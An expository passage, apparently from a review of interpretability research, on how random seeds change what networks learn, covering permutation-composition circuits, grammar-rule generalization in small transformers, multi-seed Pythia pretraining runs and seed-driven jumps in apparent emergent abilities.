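Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple representations, measuring complexity by the number of dimensions. A *faithful* representation gives every permutation a different matrix, so it can identify the answer on its own. The smallest faithful representations are standard and standard-sign, with four dimensions each. The researchers therefore expected no network to learn anything larger, and no preference between these two.

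Both expectations were wrong. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, even though standard-sign gives a lower loss for the same total size of weights. The networks also didn't always learn smaller representations first. On the even permutations of five objects, two of the four MLPs learned the four-dimensional representation before either of the three-dimensional ones.

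One possible reason is that some representations need more neurons. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that networks build each circuit from a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. The smallest set for standard has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. Standard-sign also reverses the vectors for odd permutations, so its smallest set includes the five opposite vectors as well. With ten vectors, its circuit needs 100 neurons.

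This fits the frequencies better than dimension does, but it can't fully explain them. If neurons were scarce, wider networks should learn standard-sign more often, yet Chughtai and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons and noticed no effect on which representations appeared. The first MLP in the table of seeds is also hard to explain. It had 128 neurons, but complete circuits for standard-sign, standard and 5d-a would take at least 161, so at least one of its circuits must have been incomplete.

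Another explanation is the initial weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if it has complex entries. The proof covers a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU and is trained on every pair. In the paper's experiment on permutations of four objects, more neurons settled on the higher-dimensional representations because random initial weights contain more of them.

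For five objects, 6d makes up 30% (36/120) of a random embedding and sign less than 1%, yet sign appeared early and 6d never did. The head start must therefore matter less in a 128-neuron network trained with weight decay. He and colleagues also counted neurons within a wide network, rather than the share of runs that end up with a representation.

### Strong and weak universality

*Strong universality* is the claim that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. *Weak universality* is the claim that they share underlying principles, but each run implements these somewhat arbitrarily. Chughtai and colleagues argue that their results support only the weak version. The networks learn circuits from a single family, which has one circuit for each irreducible representation, and the seed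 affects which of them a network learns.

If strong universality held, a researcher could analyze one network and conclude that networks trained on this task use the sign and standard representations. The 50 runs rule out that inference. Under weak universality, the researcher can still say that such networks compose permutations using representations, provided that the proposed algorithm is right. But instead of claiming that some change in the data "makes networks learn standard-sign", the researcher would have to say how the change affects how often they learn it.

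Some details may still be the same in every run, such as the early appearance of the sign representation for five objects, but identifying them requires comparing many runs. Detailed analysis of one network revealed only two of the six possible circuits. If one run in ten learns a representation, it will be absent from all of four runs about 66% of the time, but from all of 50 runs only about 0.5% of the time. Chughtai and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check their explanations in many models, and hope this will eventually yield a "periodic table" of the features networks can learn.

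### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the MLP experiment with 128 seeds for five objects and 100 seeds for six. They reached a different conclusion about what the networks compute.

Their explanation uses subgroups. The 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is form a *subgroup*, because composing any two of them gives another. Following each with the same permutation gives a *coset*, such as the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. The 120 permutations divide into five such cosets, one for each place the object can go.

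Suppose a neuron has to detect whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens exactly when b moves it to some place k and a then moves whatever is in place k to place 1. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for a, if a moves the object in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
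| Number for b, if b moves the object in place 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel only if k is the same for both, so a sum of zero means that ab belongs to the coset. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero as well, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The answers for all 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify the permutation.

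More than 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on the cosets of a subgroup, and most of these were almost exactly constant on each coset. Removing the other neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks trained to compose permutations of five objects. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

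The logits can't easily show which algorithm a network uses. For the subgroups that keep one object in place, the number of cosets that ab and c share is the number of objects they both move to the same place. That number is always one more than the trace of the standard matrix for abc⁻¹. A network that counts cosets would therefore produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for their algorithm.

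On this reading, every network had some neurons for sign and some for the subgroups that keep one object in place, but the mix of other subgroups varied with the seed. Strong universality therefore fails whichever account is right.

### Attempts to reconcile and verify the accounts

Wu and colleagues showed that a neuron's response to one input can both fit a single representation and be constant on cosets. They proved that this happens exactly when the response comes from one of their sets of vectors. For the standard representation, the set is five equally spaced vectors in four dimensions. With four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

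Their account also fills in the step that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. If u and u′ range over the set, and v is a direction shared by all the neurons in the circuit, the logit for c is

−Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)u′ × ReLU(vᵀ(u − u′)).

For the right answer, the matrix is the identity. The ReLU is zero when u and u′ are the same, so only pairs of different vectors contribute to the logit. Their product is negative, and the minus sign makes it positive. For a wrong answer, the matrix can turn u′ into u, and the minus sign then lowers the logit. For the standard representation, they prove that no wrong answer can have a higher logit than the right one.

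Wu and colleagues tested each account by trying to derive a guarantee of the network's accuracy from it. They built an idealized network that implements the account exactly and calculated how far its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. They then put an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead exceeds that limit, the real network must be right. If the account is good, computing the guarantee should take less time than checking every input.

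Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They rightly do not treat this as a refutation of the coset account, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

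The guarantees from their own account were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The method makes this split more likely, because the idealized network has the same lead on every input. But the networks themselves also differed. In some of those with a 0% guarantee, the direction v varied between neurons, and these networks had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing.

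Wu and colleagues also re-examined experiments that Stander and colleagues had offered as causal evidence for cosets. They repeated them on addition modulo 53, where networks cannot be using cosets because 53 is prime. Each figure is an average over 128 runs:

| Change to the trained network | Permutations: accuracy (loss) | Addition modulo 53: accuracy (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% (1.97 × 10⁻⁶) | 99.55% (0.0711) |
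| Swap the two embeddings | 1% (4.76) | 3.85% (4.15) |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% (22.39) | 0% (17.2) |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% (1.97 × 10⁻⁶) | 99.69% (0.0663) |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% (3.69 × 10⁻¹³) | 99.88% (0.0045) |

The results follow the same pattern, so these tests can't show that a network uses cosets. Stander and colleagues had found the improvement from the absolute value especially hard to reconcile with matrix multiplication. According to Wu and colleagues, the change roughly doubles the neurons' useful output, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate.

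Researchers have not settled on one description. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset results refuted the universality of the representation algorithm. That claim is too strong, because the same neurons fit both patterns. They also conjecture that their approximate cosets could cover permutations as well as modular addition, but leave this untested. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still starts from representations and extends them to modular multiplication, where some numbers have no inverse.

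### Disputes between analysts and differences between runs

Wu and colleagues found that all 100 of their networks had neurons that fit single representations and were concentrated on cosets, so the dispute did not arise because one team's seeds had produced matrices and the other's cosets. Each team could have trained another thousand networks and found its own pattern in all of them. Progress came from examining the neurons more closely and from testing the interventions on a task where cosets are impossible. Differences between seeds also don't fully explain the disagreement over Clock and Pizza.

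Only more runs can show whether the training procedure leads every run to learn standard-sign. More runs also show how widely an explanation applies. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that theirs explained only about half of their networks.

As with modular addition, how much the runs differ depends on what counts as the same circuit. Stander and colleagues found neurons that follow the cosets of a ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon. In some runs these neurons fit one of the two five-dimensional representations, and in others they fit the other. Those runs learned different circuits if we classify circuits by representation, but the same circuit if we classify them by subgroup.

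## Transformers that choose between two grammar rules

In two small grammar tasks, transformers that score perfectly on sentences like those in training can give opposite answers to a new kind of sentence, whereas the accurate networks trained on permutations all give the same answers, whichever circuits they use. The grammar training data fits two simple rules, and a network's answers to the new sentences show which one it follows. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained 50 networks on each of several versions of this data. They found that the data affects both which rule the networks learn and how much networks with different seeds disagree.

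### Two rules that fit the same sentences

In *question formation*, the network turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result:

- The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into clauses.

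In this sentence, the first auxiliary is also the main one. But in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause that describes the unicorn, and the main one is "does". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Every question in the training data fits both rules, and every question in the out-of-distribution test fits only the hierarchical one. Researchers check the first word of the network's question. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. The data has four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't), so guessing among them gives 25%. On the in-distribution test, a network that follows either rule scores 100%.

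*Tense inflection* works the same way. The network changes a sentence from the past to the present tense and must produce a singular or plural verb. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule matches the verb to the subject, "zebra", and gives "smiles". The linear rule matches it to the nearest noun, "peacocks", and gives "smile". In the training sentences, the subject and the nearest noun are always both singular or both plural.

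Linguists care about this choice because children reliably learn the hierarchical rule, even though most sentences they hear fit both rules. Noam Chomsky argued that children must therefore be born with a constraint against linear rules. Neural networks have no such constraint, so researchers use them to test what a learner can pick up from the sentences alone.

### Earlier studies with many runs

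McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained six architectures on each of two small versions of English, using 100 sets of initial weights for each combination. Accuracy on the new questions often varied considerably within an architecture. In one case, most networks scored low but one was nearly perfect. The researchers warned against judging an architecture from a few runs. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) later supplied the tense-inflection data.

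In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), transformers had a median accuracy of 0.03% on the new questions, with almost no difference between runs. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed this to researchers ending training too early, once in-distribution accuracy levelled off. At that point, Murty and colleagues' own networks averaged below 40% on the new questions. With much longer training, the average reached about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. They call this late improvement *structural grokking*. It differs from ordinary grokking, in which accuracy jumps on in-distribution examples, because in-distribution accuracy is already high and the improvement is on new sentence structures.

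The training objective matters too. The earlier transformers learned to predict only the question, while those of Murty and colleagues learned to predict every word of both the statement and the question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives with five seeds each. Models trained to predict every word averaged 76% on question formation, with some seeds at 100%. At the standard settings, no run with any other objective reached 100% on this task.

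The average was misleading in one of their further tests. A 12-layer network that predicted only the words of the question averaged 60% across five seeds, but three of them scored 100%, so the other two must have averaged about 0%.

### Changing one kind of training sentence

Qin and colleagues wanted to know which training sentences lead transformers to learn the hierarchical rule. They distinguish *centre-embedded* sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb (such as "who doesn't sing" in the unicorn example), from *right-branching* sentences, which add clauses only at the end (such as "that do wait").

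Centre-embedded sentences can't appear among the training questions, because they would give away which auxiliary to move. But half of the original training examples are *copying* examples, in which the network only has to repeat a statement. These can include centre-embedded sentences without showing how to turn one into a question. Qin and colleagues changed the copying examples, kept the questions the same, and trained with the same 50 seeds each time. Every condition reached 100% in-distribution accuracy, but the results on the new questions differed greatly:

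| Copying examples | Accuracy on the new questions |
|---|---|
| None | No run above 75% |
| Right-branching only | Close to 25%, as from guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Consistently 0%, the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | Stable runs near 0% or 100%, others fluctuating |
| Centre-embedded only | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

This retraining contrast has enough runs to rule out luck. None of the 50 runs without copying examples exceeded 75%. If the data made no difference, even six of 50 runs above 75% in the other condition would have been unlikely (p = 0.03). With centre-embedded copying, far more than six runs exceeded 75%.

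Removing the copying examples is still a poor way to isolate the cause, because it also halves the training data and leaves no subjects with a clause attached. McCoy and colleagues had included copying to provide such subjects. They are also missing when networks are trained only on right-branching sentences, and those networks' 25% suggests confusion rather than a preference for the linear rule.

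Comparing the third and last rows avoids both problems. Both conditions have 50,000 questions and 50,000 copying examples, and both include centre-embedded sentences. With 1% centre-embedded sentences, the runs consistently follow the linear rule, and with 100% they mostly follow the hierarchical one. This difference is almost as large as the scale allows, so variation between seeds cannot explain it.

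Small changes to the data mix also have large effects at either end of the range. Replacing 500 of the 50,000 centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones sharply reduced median accuracy. At the other end, the runs learned the linear rule with only 500 centre-embedded sentences and no rule with none.

The same pattern appeared in tense inflection, with one complication. Networks mostly applied the hierarchical rule to new centre-embedded sentences, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", whatever the training mixture. They applied it to simpler sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", only if the training data contained enough centre embedding. A network can therefore follow different rules for different kinds of sentence, so anyone claiming that it "learned the hierarchical rule" has to specify for which sentences.

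### Runs that do not settle

The original question-formation data contains both kinds of copying example. On this data, every run's accuracy on the new questions fell to 0% once the training loss had levelled off, as the linear rule predicts. Accuracy then rose at different times in different runs, and in many it swung widely while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. The training schedule made the weight updates steadily smaller, which should have reduced the swings, but in some runs they continued throughout training.

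To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated its *total variation*, the average size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/N) × Σ |Acc_i − Acc_(i−1)|,

where Acc_i is the accuracy on the new questions at test i and N is the number of tests. Training lasted 300,000 steps, so N is 150. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of only 100/150, or 0.67 points, however fast it climbs. A run that jumps between 30% and 70% at every test has a total variation of about 40 points.

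In every mixture tested, the stable runs, meaning those with low total variation, finished near 0% or near 100%. With 10% right-branching sentences, stable runs finished at both ends. With more one-sided data, most stable runs finished at the same end. The even mixtures had the largest share of unstable runs.

As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the final accuracies are clearly bimodal only when the unstable runs are left out. Across all 50 runs, many values fall in between. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, make the stronger claim that rule-following is all-or-nothing. They trained 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seed, and found a linear and a hierarchical cluster. Their published figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks gave the hierarchical answer an average probability above one half. But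 they found the clusters with t-SNE, a plotting method that can make groups look more separate than they are, so Qin and colleagues' more cautious description is safer.

Li and colleagues also searched these networks for an attention component that focuses on the main auxiliary. The same figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with this component generalized hierarchically, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Yet disabling it changed average accuracy on the new questions by less than one percentage point. The component's presence helps predict which rule a run follows, but the component does not seem to carry out the rule.

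The same study also found instability outside grammar, in a second task. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets, which the networks could do by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets nest properly. The two rules disagree on the string "))((", which has matching counts but does not nest. Every network settled on the in-distribution data, but only 53% settled on the new strings, meaning that accuracy stayed below 20% or above 80% for nearly all the remaining training. The 53% figure somewhat understates stability, because a few networks classified new strings by their first bracket alone, which gives about 55% accuracy and so could never count as settled.

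Li and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately. The two had about the same influence, and either could change accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 points. Depth and weight decay also mattered. All two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned nesting, and all one-layer networks with any weight decay learned counting. With other settings, two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule.

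### Two rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that a single network can contain both grammar rules. They used *pruning*, switching off selected attention components without changing any weights. One network scored 30% on the new questions after 15,000 training steps. The researchers pruned it to get a smaller network that scored 100%, and pruned it differently to get another that scored 0% but still answered every in-distribution question correctly. The first follows the hierarchical rule and the second follows the linear rule. Pruning could still produce both kinds of smaller network for most of the rest of training.

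Selecting components to fit a rule might create the rule instead of finding it. The researchers tested this by pruning networks with random weights, which produced neither rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer extract a network that follows the linear rule, even with 128 combinations of pruning settings.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the swings in accuracy may come from competition between such subnetworks, with each kind of training sentence strengthening one of them. This would explain why training is least stable when the kinds are evenly mixed. But they did not track subnetworks through the swings to test this, and one result from Ahuja and colleagues does not fit the explanation well. Networks with a single attention component per layer averaged about 70% on the new questions, but pruning them did not reliably produce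 a subnetwork that followed either rule.

The two teams also disagree about why the hierarchical rule appears. According to Ahuja and colleagues, a hierarchical grammar describes the whole dataset more simply than a linear one, and training favours simpler descriptions. Qin and colleagues object that this explains neither why the hierarchical rule comes so late nor why only some seeds learn it. A general preference for simplicity could explain the average result, but it would not be enough on its own to explain the variation between seeds.

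### How variety in the data affects stability

A run can be stable without following either rule. Qin and colleagues showed this by changing only the number of different *syntax trees* in the copying examples. A syntax tree is a diagram of how the words in a sentence group together. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. Each dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded copying examples. They counted a run as following a rule if it finished above 95% or below 5%.

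With very little variety, training was fairly stable, but the runs generally memorized particular structures instead of following either rule. When all the copying examples shared one tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to new questions with that tree or a similar one, but did no better than guessing on questions with very different trees. Training was least stable with moderate variety and most stable with high variety, when most runs followed the hierarchical rule.

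Variety also mattered when Qin and colleagues kept 99% of the copying examples right-branching and varied only the trees in the remaining 1%. That 1% was 500 sentences, or 0.5% of all the training examples. Runs with different seeds consistently followed the linear rule only when those 500 sentences were diverse.

The memorizing runs were also stable at intermediate accuracy, so measuring stability by total variation does not force stable runs to finish near 0% or 100%. This matters for the link between stability and rules because accuracy near either end has little room to move in one direction, which could by itself lower total variation there.

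### What changes in a comparison between two datasets

These experiments show that the size of the seed spread depends on the training data. With 99% right-branching copying examples, every run scores about 0%, so the spread is close to zero, but a different mixture of the same two kinds of sentence spreads the runs across the whole scale. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread separately in each condition of a retraining contrast, rather than make the common assumption that the spread in one condition also applies to the other.

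This is unavoidable when a run can only succeed or fail. If a share q of the runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the standard deviation is 100 × √(q(1 − q)) points. It is 0 when no run succeeds, 30 when one in ten does and 50 when half do. Any change in the data that raises q from zero also raises the spread, which is one reason to use tests designed for two-outcome data. The share of successful runs may also change with the size of the network. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reuses these data mixtures to study variation across seeds.

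The second lesson concerns when training stops. Suppose that, late in training, a run scores 20% at half of the tests and 90% at the other half. (This is an invented example.) Whether its final network looks linear or hierarchical is then partly an accident of the last step. If a researcher picks a late stopping point at random, the variance of final accuracy across runs has two parts:

(variance between the runs' late averages) + (average variance within a run over late training).

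Averaging each run's accuracy over many late checkpoints reduces the fluctuation within runs and requires no further training. Neither this averaging nor a longer test reduces the variation between runs. The gender-bias measurements on the MultiBERTs also fluctuated late in training, so the problem is not confined to models trained on tiny grammars.

Swings in accuracy also affect which runs count as successes. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of several depths, counted the runs whose accuracy on the new questions ever passed 80%, and found that networks of medium depth succeeded most often. Their count would include a run that passed 80% briefly and then fell back, but that run might count as a failure if they looked only at the final checkpoint. The success rates would probably then be lower, though the ranking of depths may well stay the same.

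### From 72 words to natural language

Qin and colleagues trained their networks on sentences generated from only 72 words and a short list of grammatical rules, so they could control exactly which evidence the data contained. Their experiments show that a small part of the training data can determine how a network generalizes and can change how much the results vary between seeds. We can't infer from them how much centre embedding or how many trees a model of ordinary English would need.

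Studies with natural text have found much smaller effects. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on Wikipedia text with or without two kinds of sentence: those with a noun between the subject and its verb, and those with deeply embedded clauses. They then trained all the models on more text without such sentences. When both stages were in English, accuracy on a verb agreement test, where guessing gives 50%, was 61.5% for models trained on such sentences and 56.0% for the others. This difference is modest compared with the switch from one rule to the other in the small-grammar experiments, though the second stage may have weakened the effect.

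Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested question formation directly. They trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words, either from Wikipedia or from a mixture that resembles what children hear, with three seeds per condition. The models preferred the correct question to the incorrect one in only 52% to 61% of pairs. Removing the sentences that directly demonstrate the hierarchical rule changed the average by at most 1.4 points. Qin and colleagues instead varied indirect evidence, which Yang and colleagues left in the text. The training questions in Qin and colleagues' study never demonstrated the rule.

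Models trained on natural data may also behave in ways that fit neither rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports ten runs per condition on speech addressed to children. In-distribution accuracy barely changed between runs, but how the models handled the new questions depended heavily on which two auxiliaries the sentence contained. Neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule predicts this, because neither depends on the specific words.

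Ordinary text may still lead transformers to the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues point to earlier work in which transformers pretrained on large amounts of natural language, then fine-tuned on question formation, did generalize hierarchically. Yang and colleagues stopped training once performance on held-out text stopped improving, and this kind of early stopping had hidden structural grokking in the small grammar. Their low scores may be partly due to when they stopped, and three seeds would be too few to reveal a minority of runs that had learned the rule.

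## Language models pretrained from many seeds

Unlike BERT, most current language models predict the next word. Pretraining one is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it, but a few groups have trained models with up to ten seeds per model size. These runs often answer individual questions differently, even though their average test scores are nearly the same. Experiments with hundreds of smaller or partly retrained models show that some runs can have a specific ability that others lack, even though only the seed differs. This affects claims that models gain an ability once they reach a certain size, because the evidence is usually one run per size.

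### Fifty pretraining runs

Pythia is a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 50 runs in all. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a collection of English documents. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the documents. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of equal length, so the contents of the sequences also differed in each new run.

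On eight standard tests, runs of the same size got similar scores. On four of them, every model did about as well as guessing, which left little room for seeds to differ. The runs also went through the same phases at about the same time. Scores began to rise after about 1,000 steps, and most of the improvement came between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

To compare these phases, van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. All but two of the 50 runs moved through the states in a simple sequence without going back.

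The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Their training loss spiked, their test scores dropped suddenly, and they were the only runs to finish more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their weights departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final score from its states took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method would save little computing time.

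Both outliers are of the largest size, but this is only weak evidence that bigger models are less stable, because two outliers placed at random among the 50 runs would share a size about 18% of the time. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often training goes wrong. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56% (95% interval).

Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. They may be right about their tests, but most of the variation in the MultiBERTs' bias scores came from pretraining.

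### How often two runs give the same answer

To compare the runs' answers to individual questions, van der Wal and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each model chose answers independently of the other but kept its own rate of choosing each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

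Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If a test has four options and both models use them equally often, p_e is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions. In this invented example with 1,000 questions, both models score 60%:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 500 |
| Only the first model right | 100 |
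| Only the second model right | 100 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 125 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 175 |

Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early peak arose because the models all chose the same wrong answers at that stage, so it probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same things. After step 10,000, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers but no closer to those of the other seeds.

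Every kappa compares one of the new runs with the original, seed 0. According to Pythia Paths, an anonymous note on the released files, the original models at the two smallest sizes were trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, unlike the nine new runs. If so, the kappas for those sizes partly reflect a difference in training data. The problem does not affect the three larger sizes.

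Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models give to every possible next token. For two models with probabilities p and q, they calculated the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is 0 if the models agree completely and grows as their predictions move apart. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text.

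At first, the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they became more alike, as they all learned how common each token is overall. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they began to use the context and became less alike. Their loss fell throughout this period, so their predictions were improving as they diverged.

After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. For rare tokens, the models finished further apart than they started. They agreed more on function words such as "the" than on nouns and verbs. The five seeds at 410 million weights include one of the two outliers, so normal runs of that size may agree more closely than these five did.

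### Initial weights and data order

The PolyPythias collection includes six extra models with 160 million weights, intended to separate the two sources of randomness. EleutherAI, the research group that released them, labels three as differing from the original only in data order and three as differing only in initial weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models supposed to have different initial weights were trained from the same weights as the original model. Their weights differ from the original's at step 0, as they should, but are identical at step 1, so something had evidently reset them. The only trace of the new seed was in the optimizer, which updates the weights using a running average of past gradients and had kept a gradient calculated from the discarded weights.

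These three models therefore repeat the original run with a small disturbance at the start. Their final weights were still about as far from the original's as the weights of the models with a different data order. Summers and Dinneen found a similar result with one-bit changes to image classifiers.

The mistake affects a study that appeared two months earlier. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far different kinds of text move a model's weights towards their final values. Literature tended to contribute more early in training, and science and technology more later. This pattern held across nearly all seeds. It varied somewhat more between models with different data orders than between models labelled as having different initial weights. Because the models in the second group share their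 initial weights, the comparison can't show which source of randomness matters more.

Tang and colleagues trained new models to make the comparison properly. They were studying *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a preference from another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to prefer an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. They counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

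| Teacher and student start from | Students above every control |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% |
| Models with the same initial weights but different data orders | 47% |
| Models with different initial weights but the same data order | 16% |
| Models that differ in both | 19% |

By this measure, sharing initial weights matters much more than sharing a data order. But when students learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead of its numbers, even pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The experiment measures how preferences pass between models, so it doesn't show how much the initial weights alone would change test scores.

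The original run was also difficult to repeat. Tang and colleagues retrained the 160-million-weight Pythia with the same initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Preferences passed between the copy and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders. In another copy, made with newer software, subliminal learning rose much less than usual during pretraining. They later noticed that the newer software used a different learning-rate schedule, which made the total learning rate about 6% higher. Researchers who compare new runs with an older released model could mistake the effects of such a difference for the effects of changing the data.

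### Two explanations for sudden abilities

As language models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly, but on some tasks accuracy stays near zero over a range of sizes and then jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes two rival explanations for these *emergent abilities*.

One explanation, which the paper associates with Wei and colleagues (2022), is that a model needs a certain size before it can learn a particular skill. The other, from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), is that many jumps are artifacts of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a 40-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. If accuracy on single digits rises steadily from 90% to 95% and then 99%, the share of completely right answers jumps from 1.5% to 13% and then 67%.

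If the scoring causes the jump, the jump should disappear under a continuous measure such as loss. It often does, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still improved suddenly.

The curves in this debate usually show one run per size or the average of a few runs. In the same paper, Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested whether differences between seeds could also produce jumps.

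### Hundreds of seeds on addition and counting

For each network size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another. They increased the size by adding layers or attention heads, which work in parallel. The training examples had up to 35 digits for addition and up to 30 numbers for counting. The tests used 40 digits and 60 numbers to check whether a network had learned a method that also works for longer problems.

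At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs solving the longer problems and others mostly failing. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, because the successful runs eventually became the larger group.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted what a researcher would see with only one run per size, by following the same seed number across sizes. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly, while the curve for seed 205 was almost straight. The same seed number gives unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

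Such a curve can be misleading. Suppose a skill appears in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size would see a single jump from failure to success about 57% of the time, and the size at which it occurred would be a matter of luck. In nearly all the other cases, the skill would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

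Networks with a single layer were nearly perfect at counting to the lengths in their training data, but they never learned to count beyond them, however wide they were. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the experiments on width, and they already formed a separate cluster at those sizes. Success became the most common result only in larger networks, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed for success.

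On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but there were fewer of them at the intermediate widths. The average alone would suggest that adding width made the networks worse at counting.

To check whether the scoring had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure based on loss. For each test sequence they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged over all N sequences:

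error = (1/N) Σ max_i L_i,

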